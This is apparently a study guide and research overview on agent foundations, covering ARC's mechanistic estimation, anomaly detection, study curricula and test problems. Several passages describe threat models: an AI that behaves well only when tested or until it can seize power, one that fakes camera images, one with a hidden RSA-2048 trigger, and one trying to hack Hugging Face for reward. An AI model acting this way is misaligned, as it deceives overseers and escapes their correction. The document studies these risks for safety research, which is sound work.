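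If a network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs checked, the rule does not let the estimator predict that the network usually outputs 1 unless something known about its structure explains the result. Though this can look perverse, it stops the estimator from relying on test results that an AI would also produce if it behaved well only when it was being tested.

Such an estimator can still compete with sampling if it has information about the network's structure. In ARC's example, a circuit takes 100 bits as input, but only the first ten affect the output. The circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. An estimator that uses the fact that only those ten bits matter can get the exact percentage by checking all 1,024 combinations.

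Because "mechanistic" has no definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, but ARC can test it on one kind of network at a time.

### One step of cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed estimator, *cumulant propagation*, starts with the distribution of a network's inputs and works out the approximate distribution of the numbers in each successive layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input Z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has

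$$E[\text{ReLU}(Z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399, \qquad \text{Var}[\text{ReLU}(Z)] = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$$

These two numbers pass to the next layer. Suppose a ReLU unit there receives the difference between two independent outputs of this kind. Its input has a mean of 0.399 − 0.399 = 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. If we treat this input as normal, the unit's mean output is √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329.

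The true mean is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the unit's input isn't normally distributed. A quarter of the time, both of the earlier outputs are 0, so their difference is also 0. Sampling, which means feeding in random numbers and averaging the outputs, would need about 120 runs to get a typical error this small.

The mean and variance are the first two in a series of quantities called *cumulants*. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. In the example, the third is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313. Wider layers also make the estimate more accurate, because a sum of many independent numbers is close to normal. If the unit added 128 outputs and subtracted another 128, the mean and variance alone would give an estimate within about 0.04% of the true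 value.

The units in a real network are correlated, so the algorithm also has to track covariances and higher-order joint cumulants. In a wide network with n units per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of roughly 1/nᴷ. Each additional order makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

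One run of such a network takes about n² steps, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε² when the number of layers is fixed and ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but their main experiments used ReLU.

In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The theory implies that it would outperform sampling again in wider networks, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as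 networks become very deep, or in narrow networks when the required error is very small. The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which is taken up by minor operations in the current code.

The method's advantage grew for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities that small, sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than always guessing zero.

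They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. They adjusted the small network's weights to reduce the estimated error, without running it on any sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, probably because the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned, and the method has good guarantees only for random weights. Every network that matters for safety is trained, so the lack of good guarantees for trained weights is the main gap between these results and ARC's goal.

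### Coincidences and advice

A *heuristic argument* makes an estimate from plausible but unproved assumptions, most often that two things are independent. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime about one time in 190. The real figure is nearer one in 145, partly because the two numbers are always both odd or both even. The same argument fails completely for a number and its immediate neighbour, because one of them is always even. In each case, someone can identify the structure that the first argument missed and use it to make a better argument.

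ARC hopes that this is always possible. *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe things they can't prove. They believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π. If one digit were more common for no reason, it would be an outrageous coincidence. According to Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC has made a version of this principle precise in a restricted setting.

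The principle allows for ordinary luck. As Jacob Hilton of ARC explains, 10 bits are enough to specify any one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance. Such coincidences need an explanation only if they happen much more often than chance predicts.

A trained network does many things that would be extremely unlikely in a random one, such as giving thousands of correct answers in a row. An estimator designed for random networks will therefore be badly wrong about a trained one unless it also receives *advice*, a description of the structure that training has put into the weights. The advice is the π in the matching sampling principle. It can be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to use it.

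Winer calls ARC's ideas about advice half-baked. ARC currently guesses that advice should resemble a short program that would produce a network like the one being studied. For example, a few pages of code containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle determine all of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. But running that code would take as long as training did, so ARC imagines adding longer programs that run faster. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

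ARC expects to have to watch a network during training to find this structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If an AI's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who watched the training could record each piece of structure as it appeared. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of its principle, in which a second algorithm follows the training and builds the explanation in roughly the time that training takes. This could double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

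### The planned pipeline

Winer describes how the parts would fit together in a pipeline, most of which doesn't exist yet. Developers would monitor training to detect new structure, turn the structure into advice, and use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure on a given distribution of inputs. They would then train the AI to reduce this estimate.

| Part | State in 2026 |
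|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Working algorithms for random MLPs and some other random problems; partial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer |
| Advice about structure | No fully understood non-trivial example |
| Inputs from the real world | Specific technical questions, with little work on them so far |
| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | Very little recent work |
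| Anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture |

Researchers cannot learn how often people ask an AI for help with homework by analysing a network, so they have to sample real-world inputs, which seems to conflict with the ban on sampling. Winer argues that it is safe to generalise from samples of the world but not from samples of the network's behaviour, because training has shaped the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world in this way. Researchers could use data to estimate the distribution of inputs, then calculate mechanistically how the network would respond to those inputs.

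The pipeline also needs a mathematical function that scores what the AI does. The function would have to distinguish actions that make the world good from actions that only make people think it is good, which is also a problem in ELK. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the plan.

Anomaly detection could solve both deception and reward gaming if it worked. But nobody has managed to define mathematically what it means for a network to do well "for the wrong reasons", and ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it works on finding explanations.

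### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

David Matolcsi, whose criticism of infra-Bayesianism came up earlier, is also a former ARC researcher. His *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that a detector would often mistake new events for bad ones. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never appeared in the examples, so the detector raises a false alarm. Matolcsi fears that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set it off, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases.

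ARC's answer is to check whether two cameras would still agree if the AI had carried out only half of its actions. If the AI had faked both pictures, half of its actions would fake only one, so one camera would show the diamond and the other would not. If it had honestly defended the diamond, the diamond might be lost with only half of those actions, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but notes that the test would also flag an honest AI that stops a robber from tampering with the cameras. If we removed half of that AI's actions, the robber would reach one camera, and the pictures would disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution to it.

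A detector might also miss an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power, because the AI would attack for the same reason it had behaved well, to gain power in the long run. This objection is hard to answer without a definition of "the same reason".

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that some did well on particular tasks but none worked across all the models and tasks. None used the kind of explanation ARC is looking for, so the result is only weak evidence about ARC's plan.

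Matolcsi is also pessimistic about estimating rare failures. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi asks for the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending. ARC's usual reply was that estimates need only be as good as what the model "knows". After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't say what this meant. On one reading, it means extracting a probability that a scheming AI is using in its plans, which is the original ELK problem.

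Christiano's old example of a hidden trigger is even harder to deal with. An AI could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution of inputs that developers prepare in advance will give those factors an extremely low probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be too small to influence training, though the danger would be real once somebody found the factors. ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

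One of Matolcsi's complaints is now partly out of date. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC's main experimental evidence was Wu and Hilton's test on small language models. In that test, a method based on ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output. The method still beat plain sampling, according to Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*. The 2026 algorithm does much better against its competitors, but only on random networks with simple inputs, so the objections about trained networks and real-world inputs still apply.

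### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) presents the work as a backup plan. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, people may have only months or years to find alternatives, so it makes sense to start now.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians find surprising facts and manage to explain them, both by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, finds much more complicated behaviour, and ARC hopes it can find the explanations too. Christiano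 puts the chance of this below 50%.

In the comments, a reader asked what success would look like for a chess program, and Christiano answered that an explanation should let people predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games. The estimated chance of winning would be lower in games the program was going to throw, although the explanation would never include a statement that the program "isn't trying". Similarly, people could estimate how likely an investigation of an AI's action would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when the AI attempts a takeover. This fails if the AI could also fool the investigators, and Christiano grants that this case requires further philosophical work.

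Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data. Overall, he expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

The second bet may not take long to test. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says that fully explaining these networks would be a huge milestone, and that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

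## What to study for each programme, and how to test yourself

The four programmes need different mathematics, but proof writing, linear algebra, probability and basic computability come up in nearly all of their papers.

### The shared core

Proof writing matters most, because many of the field's definitions depend on the order of their phrases. Learnability, for example, requires one way of choosing policies to do well in every environment. If the definition only required that for every environment some policy does well, even the two-door example would be "learnable", because one policy goes left, another goes right, and one of them always finds the money. Someone who can't see why only the first definition is useful will misread most theorems about regret.

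Linear algebra describes what a network's layers do to their inputs, how its units vary together and what a probe measures. Learning it can take several attempts. Wentworth read three textbooks and took two courses in it, then took two more in linear systems. In probability, the reader should be able to calculate conditional probabilities and expectations without looking up the rules. In computability, a good target is to prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. The proof builds a program that does the opposite of whatever a proposed halting-checker predicts it will do, and a similar construction produces the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem.

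*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, requires much the same background: proofs, probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning. The Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course in AI alignment, is for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. In *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, the organisers told someone without a mathematics degree, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough for the April 2026 intake.

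### Subjects and texts by programme

Most of the texts below come from the researchers' own guides. The last column gives one starting point for each subject, and a reader who dislikes a book can replace it.

| Programme | Subject | Depth needed | Text or course |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT and tiling | First-order logic and Gödel's theorems | Prove both incompleteness theorems in outline | Boolos and colleagues, *Computability and Logic* |
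| UDT and tiling | Provability logic | Use Löb's theorem in new problems | Boolos, *The Logic of Provability* |
| UDT and tiling | Decision theory | Work out what each theory recommends in a new case | Peterson, *An Introduction to Decision Theory* |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Real and functional analysis | Use compactness and continuity in spaces of functions | Kreyszig, *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications*, chapters 1–4 |
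| Infra-Bayesianism | Measure theory | Justify swapping a limit and an integral | Folland, *Real Analysis* |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Convex analysis | Separate a point from a closed convex set | Boyd's lectures on convex optimisation |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Bandits | Prove a regret bound for a machine with several levers | Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms*, parts II, III, V and VIII |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Reinforcement learning theory | Follow a regret proof for a Markov decision process | Agarwal and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* |
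| Natural abstractions | Information theory | Manipulate entropies and divergences fluently | Cover and Thomas, *Elements of Information Theory*, chapter 2 |
| Natural abstractions | Bayes nets | Read independence off a graph | Koller and Friedman, *Probabilistic Graphical Models* |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Causal models | Distinguish observing from intervening | Pearl, *Causality* |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Machine learning | Train a small network and a probe on its activations | The Iliad modules on machine learning engineering and interpretability |
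| Eliciting latent knowledge | High-dimensional probability | Work with sums of many random variables | Vershynin, *High-Dimensional Probability* |

### Where the guides disagree

Wentworth's *Study Guide* recommends breadth over depth. Wentworth argues that if a field's usual tools were enough for its hardest problems, those problems wouldn't still be mysterious. The guide therefore advises newcomers to learn tools from many fields, including biology, economics and control theory, in just enough depth to recognise where each might apply. Wentworth suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. Wentworth also thinks it is often a good idea to skip prerequisites and the core courses in analysis.

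In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares recommends learning the basics, then studying one topic in depth, and moving between the two as needed. The guide also quotes Scott Garrabrant, who found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. Garrabrant also suggests learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. These theorems show, for example, that games have equilibria and that reflective oracles exist. Garrabrant has written a set of exercises on them.

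Kosoy's *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* is far more demanding. It lists chapters from more than a dozen textbooks on subjects from functional analysis to category theory, followed by research papers on reinforcement learning. Kosoy admits to not having read all the books cover to cover and invites better suggestions.

Kosoy and Wentworth disagree most clearly about analysis. Kosoy's list includes functional analysis and graduate-level probability. A reader of Wentworth's guide also argued for real analysis, measure theory and a serious course on Gödel's theorems. Wentworth replied that intermediate courses review the useful parts of analysis as needed, and that the concepts in logic matter more than the full proofs, which are tedious.

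Each researcher gives good advice for their own programme. The main theorems about natural latents need only entropies and sums over finitely many values. Infra-Bayesianism needs analysis from the start, because even the classical results it builds on require it. One proof in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a companion to Gelb's introductory series, uses a topology on the space of policies and the dominated convergence theorem, which gives conditions for swapping a limit and an integral. Wentworth's advice on logic suits tiling badly, because the Löbian obstacle arises from details that a conceptual summary tends to leave out.

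An analysis course is useful even for work on natural abstractions, because it trains people to look for gaps between finite and infinite cases, like the one Soares found in Wentworth's early theorems.

There is little evidence about which way of studying works best. Wentworth observes that researchers' recommendations usually match the paths they took themselves. Four years after the guide appeared, one reader said they had studied roughly what it lists and found it useful for modelling the world, but didn't yet know whether it would help improve the world. Another reader sensibly suggested studying one or two small topics in extreme depth, because some changes of perspective only come after the basics.

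### Which guides are out of date

Soares's guide has had only light updates since 2015, according to a 2022 note. Its advice on basic textbooks is still good, but its research sections are out of date. The guide predates logical induction, so it describes reasoning under logical uncertainty as having no formal theory. It also directs readers to a forum that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum have since replaced. Some book titles are easier to find in an older version, *MIRI Research Guide*, which recommends the first two chapters of Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory* for tiling. In the comments on that version, Soares calls the book "rather brutal" and suggests an introductory logic text instead.

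In the same comments, a programmer and Soares argued about whether newcomers need to know modern AI. The programmer, who was trying to build a general AI at home, said that theorists who ignored real systems would make assumptions no real system could meet. Soares answered that Shannon hadn't needed the game-playing tricks of 1950 to describe ideal chess. That answer still works for someone proving theorems about UDT, but not for someone studying eliciting latent knowledge, because that problem is about what training does to a network.

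Wentworth's guide predates the theory of natural latents, so it covers the tools but not the theory. For infra-Bayesianism, Diffractor and Vanessa now advise against starting with their own sequence, because its notation is obsolete. They recommend Gelb's five-part series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. It starts with the motivation, then covers ordinary reinforcement learning theory, the same ideas with credal sets, and decision processes in which a credal set governs each move. The last part goes beyond credal sets and applies the theory to versions of Newcomb's problem.

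Reading the series won't teach someone to write their own proofs. Appel's Infra-Exercises are problem sheets that lead the reader to reinvent much of the theory, starting with its basic objects and their main theorem. They explain little about why the theory matters, and their difficulty is uneven, so they work best alongside Gelb's series. Kosoy's reading list is mostly up to date. *Lectures on Statistical Learning Theory for Alignment* adds recorded classes with homework, and *Video Lectures on the Learning Theoretic Agenda* covers Kosoy's own research, except for physicalism and agents that reason about their own thinking.

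The newest general resource is *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, which about 20 people wrote for the April 2026 course. It includes exercises with solutions, and modules on natural latents, on AIXI, and on Löb's theorem, tiling and UDT. Each module takes a day, which is enough for an introduction but not enough to learn mathematical logic. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, lists the Iliad curriculum as suggested reading. Eliciting latent knowledge has no comparable guide. The closest match is an Iliad module on how much one can prove about a network's behaviour, which ends with ARC's heuristic arguments.

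### Four test problems

A prepared reader should be able to solve each of these problems in about an hour. Each answer comes right after its problem, so it is best to try the problem before reading on.

In the problem for UDT and tiling, X and Y play a prisoner's dilemma. X cooperates if PA proves that Y cooperates, and otherwise defects. Y cooperates if PA does *not* prove that X cooperates, and otherwise defects. (Y needs an oracle, because no ordinary program can always tell that a proof doesn't exist.) If everything PA proves is true, what do X and Y do?

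X defects and Y cooperates. Suppose PA proved that Y cooperates. It would then have proved that "X cooperates" has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a theory that proves that some statement has no proof also proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. X therefore finds no proof and defects. Since "X cooperates" is false, PA doesn't prove it, so Y cooperates. A reader who answers that X cooperates because Y does has confused "Y cooperates" with "PA proves that Y cooperates" and should work through more provability logic before reading about tiling.

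The exercise for infra-Bayesianism uses the same fair coin and the same agent, which doesn't know whether it is in COPY or REVERSE HEADS. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent can now randomise, and the choice of environment can't depend on how its random choice turns out. What should it do when the coin lands heads?

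On tails it should say "tails", which helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" with probability q when the coin lands heads, its expected rewards are

$$\text{COPY: } 0.5 + 0.5q \qquad\qquad \text{REVERSE HEADS: } 0.75 - 0.5q$$

The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/4, which guarantees 0.625. The best guarantee without randomising is 0.5. Choosing q = 1/2 also lowers the whole plan's guarantee to 0.5, and a reader who gives that answer has updated each environment separately and forgotten the reward from the tails branch. A reader who finds every q equally good has averaged the two environments, treating Knightian uncertainty as even odds.

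This problem tests the central idea but not the analysis. The background chapter of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is a useful checklist for the analysis. It reviews imprecise probability, zero-sum games in which players see only their own results, and three kinds of ordinary bandit problem. Someone who finds most of it new should go back to *Bandit Algorithms*.

For natural abstractions, let the three observables be A, B and C, where A and B are independent fair bits and C is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Is there an exact natural latent, meaning a variable that each observable determines on its own and that makes all three independent when you condition on it?

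No such variable exists. A variable that A and B each determine on their own must be a constant, because A and B are independent. But a constant doesn't make the three observables independent, since any two of them determine the third. Their separate entropies add up to 3 bits and their joint entropy is only 2, so the constant leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained. A reader who says that a constant works has probably checked only pairs of observables, which are independent, and needs more practice with joint distributions.

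To test yourself on eliciting latent knowledge, suppose a diamond is in a vault on 90% of nights. Independently, on 10% of nights, somebody puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The camera shows a diamond if either the diamond or the picture is there. If the camera shows a diamond, how likely is the diamond to be in the vault? How likely is it if the owner has just put the picture there as a test? On how many random nights must inspectors open the vault to have a 95% chance of catching a reporter that only repeats what the camera shows?

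The first answer is 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. The second is 90%, because hanging up a picture doesn't affect the diamond. Anyone who gave 99% again has confused observing with intervening and should study causal models. The reporter is wrong only when the diamond is gone and the picture is up, which happens on 1% of nights, so the inspectors need 299 nights (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). If the owner hangs up a picture every night, they need only 29. Anyone who concludes that 299 inspections would solve the problem has missed the point of ELK, which is about questions that no inspector can settle.

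Someone interested in ARC's current work should also be able to derive the true mean of 0.282 in the cumulant propagation example, where a ReLU unit receives the difference between two other ReLU outputs. The exact value is 1/(2√π), which one can find by considering separately the cases in which each of the original inputs is positive or negative. A reader who can't set up the integral needs to study more probability before taking on high-dimensional problems.

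### Two timetables

The hours below are rough estimates, and a reader could easily need half or twice as many. They are based on 100 to 150 hours for a one-term university course, including problem sheets. The mathematics graduate already knows linear algebra and real analysis. The programmer can code well but has never written a proof.

| Stage | Mathematics graduate (hours) | Programmer (hours) |
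|---|---|---|
| Core: proof writing and linear algebra | 0 | 200 |
| Core: probability and computability | 40 | 160 |
| UDT and tiling: logic and provability logic | 120 | 180 |
| UDT and tiling: decision theory and papers | 60 | 80 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: analysis, measure theory and convexity | 60 | 300 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: learning theory, bandits and reinforcement learning | 140 | 180 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: Gelb's series and exercises | 80 | 120 |
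| Natural abstractions: information theory and Bayes nets | 70 | 100 |
| Natural abstractions: papers | 50 | 80 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: causal models and machine learning | 140 | 130 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: high-dimensional probability | 60 | 120 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: papers | 40 | 60 |

Including the core, the graduate needs about 160 hours for natural abstractions and the programmer about 540. They need about 220 and 620 hours respectively for UDT and tiling, about 280 and 670 for eliciting latent knowledge, and about 320 and 960 for infra-Bayesianism.

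The one published figure to compare with these comes from *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*. Gergely and Kōshin planned six weeks at four hours a week for people at the level of a mathematics major, with half the time for problem sets. Those 24 hours covered only the first part of the route to infra-Bayesianism, so 140 hours for learning theory, bandits and reinforcement learning is not excessive.

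At 10 hours a week, a graduate preparing for infra-Bayesianism would spend weeks 1–4 on the core, weeks 5–10 on measure theory and convexity, weeks 11–24 on learning theory, and weeks 25–32 on Gelb's series and the exercises. A programmer preparing for natural abstractions would spend weeks 1–20 on proofs and linear algebra, weeks 21–36 on probability and computability, weeks 37–46 on information theory and Bayes nets, and weeks 47–54 on the papers.

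The programmer should open a paper well before week 47, though. The proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable needs little more than the definition of independence, so they can work through it after a few months. Trying it early shows which prerequisites matter, and whether they enjoy this kind of work, before they spend 500 hours on it.

### AI tutors, proof checkers and fluent explanations

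Current AI models can solve problems like these and explain the answers clearly. That makes them good tutors, but it also makes it easy to agree with every step of a proof without being able to produce any of the steps yourself.

A fluent argument can also have a gap. The Iliad materials introduce utility functions with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can lead it through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. The passage concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a utility function. A reader rightly objected that the example shows that circular preferences can leave an agent worse off, but not that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. An agent might have no preference between two jobs, and still have none after one of them offers slightly more pay. It can avoid such losses by never accepting an option it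 likes less than one it has already turned down, yet no single utility function represents its preferences.

One way to find such gaps is to remove an assumption and look for a case in which the conclusion fails. In the theorem about mediators, if both observables record the same coin flip and a constant replaces the mediator, the flip is redundant but the constant doesn't determine it. The proof must therefore use mediation somewhere, and a reader who can't find where hasn't understood the proof yet.

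A tutor is most useful after the reader has written a full attempt. The reader can then ask the tutor to point out the first false step without correcting it, pose the problem again with one assumption changed, or write a proof with a deliberate mistake for the reader to find. The next day, the reader should write out the original proof on a blank page. Wentworth also recommends writing clear public explanations, which lets other people find the mistakes. The reader should work through published proofs just as patiently, which is how Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in one of Wentworth and Lorell's proofs.

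Proof checkers such as Lean and Coq reject any step that doesn't follow, which is excellent training for someone who has never had a proof marked. But they can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, as Demski found with Lean. In Lean's standard library, dividing a real number by zero gives zero. Suppose a student defines the expected utility of an action as a ratio with the action's probability as the denominator. An action the agent is certain not to take then has an expected utility of 0. If every utility is positive, the student can prove in Lean that the agent is right to avoid that action, whatever it is, without noticing that the proof depends on Emmy's division by zero.

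Contradictory assumptions are just as easy to miss, because a proof checker doesn't warn about them. Once the assumptions contradict each other, every statement has a valid proof, including the one the student hoped for. One reader of Wentworth's guide, who found that working with Coq made axioms seem less mysterious, wrongly thought that an inconsistent one would "crash". Before trying to prove a theorem, a student should therefore construct one example that satisfies all its assumptions and have the checker confirm it.

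## Choosing a programme and a first research problem

Learning this mathematics can take hundreds of hours, which is a good reason to ask first whether agent foundations research is likely to matter. Researchers disagree, and some who do it full time have doubts.

### The case for theory and the case against

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments on AI without a theory that explains them. A trend may hold for every model tested so far and break for the next one, or companies may switch to a different kind of algorithm. Developers usually deal with such surprises by trial and error. Trial and error works for a chatbot that gives offensive answers, but not for a failure that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to try again.

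Kosoy draws a comparison with climate science. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can predict warming that hasn't happened yet. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could always argue that something else was responsible. Kosoy thinks the debate about AI is in that state. But algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them before anyone builds them.

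Kosoy sees several ways for a theory of agents to affect real systems. Someone might develop a theory of deep learning good enough to connect to the theory of agents, or use the theory of agents to design a new kind of AI. Failing that, engineers could imitate a simple algorithm that has proven guarantees. Deep Q-learning, for example, replaces the table of values in an older method, Q-learning, with a neural network.

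An obvious objection to these theories is that they describe ideal agents, while companies train neural networks. Kosoy concedes that mathematicians can explain deep learning only in very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers. Guarantees proved for simpler algorithms can also fail to carry over to neural networks. Q-learning provably finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every situation, but deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, sometimes fails to settle on any policy. The objection is weaker against theorems about every agent of a certain kind. For instance, Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models applies to any trained network that meets its conditions, however the network works internally.

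Some critics think many of the problems are badly chosen. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion of how AI is affecting mathematicians, called them either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician in the discussion agreed. Tiling involves proofs about programs, which are so varied that little can be proved about them in general. Decision theory sometimes requires an account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, and that needs philosophical work before it becomes a mathematical question. The complaint seems fair for much of the work on UDT and tiling, but not for natural latents or ARC's work on random networks, where the open questions are precise and people are answering them.

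The other main worry is time. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) explains that MIRI had come to place more hope in an international agreement to halt frontier AI than in solving alignment in time. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announces a new group doing this research but admits that the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Gillen generally prioritises delaying superintelligence over technical safety work.

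Kosoy's answer is that a delay only provides time, and somebody has to use it. That is a good answer for anyone who expects a delay. But the interview predates current models, and Kosoy then expected AI to take several decades to become an existential risk. Kosoy also told Petillo that AIs breaking out of confinement and hacking computers would be a sign that appeared only when it was nearly too late. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. By Kosoy's own test, there may be much less time than Kosoy thought. This doesn't weaken the argument that a theory is needed, but it makes a newcomer less likely to be able to help finish one.

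Christiano argues for doing some of the theory now rather than leaving it all to future AI systems. If existing methods fail, he expects the months or years that follow to be chaotic. People will be short of attention, AI systems may still do conceptual work that only looks good, and their solutions will be hard to judge quickly in an unfamiliar area. He thinks such early work is possible because his 2016 essay on what transformative AI might look like still seems to him a good description of AI in 2026.

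The strength of this argument depends on how much the reader already knows. At 10 hours a week, a programmer who needs 960 hours to prepare for infra-Bayesianism would be ready in October 2028. Someone who expects superintelligence before then would do better to choose a programme that takes less preparation, or to work on policy. A mathematics graduate could be ready for natural abstractions in about four months, and so would risk much less time.

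### What is left when AI can prove theorems

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing question about arranging dots on a plane. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the model used a tricky technique from another area of mathematics, and that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted the answer into any journal "without hesitation". The same month, *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reported that AI tools could turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. Kearns and Roth both study the theory of machine learning, which is close to the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism.

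An example from agent foundations is Lorell's proof, with AI models, that a good stochastic natural latent implies a good deterministic one. People had already turned the problem into a precise statement that was probably correct and that Lean could check. AI models are very good at such problems. They can also search for counterexamples, improve constants and translate proofs into Lean.

AI models are less help when nobody knows what to prove. For example, a theory of UDT for agents with limited computing power needs a definition of what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. Until someone proposes one, there is no theorem for an AI to prove. Resolution, a non-profit that launched in 2026 to speed up alignment theory with AI, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It says that AI models are not yet as good as the best human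 researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem in pure mathematics that was clearly true, and clearly straightforward to prove, as soon as Bessis thought of it.

People also have to judge whether a theorem is relevant to safety, which Lean can't check, as Demski found. The tiling theorem that assumes Policy Coordination is correct and has a short proof, but the people who proved it think it explains almost nothing. An AI that produced a hundred theorems like it would add work for whoever had to read them.

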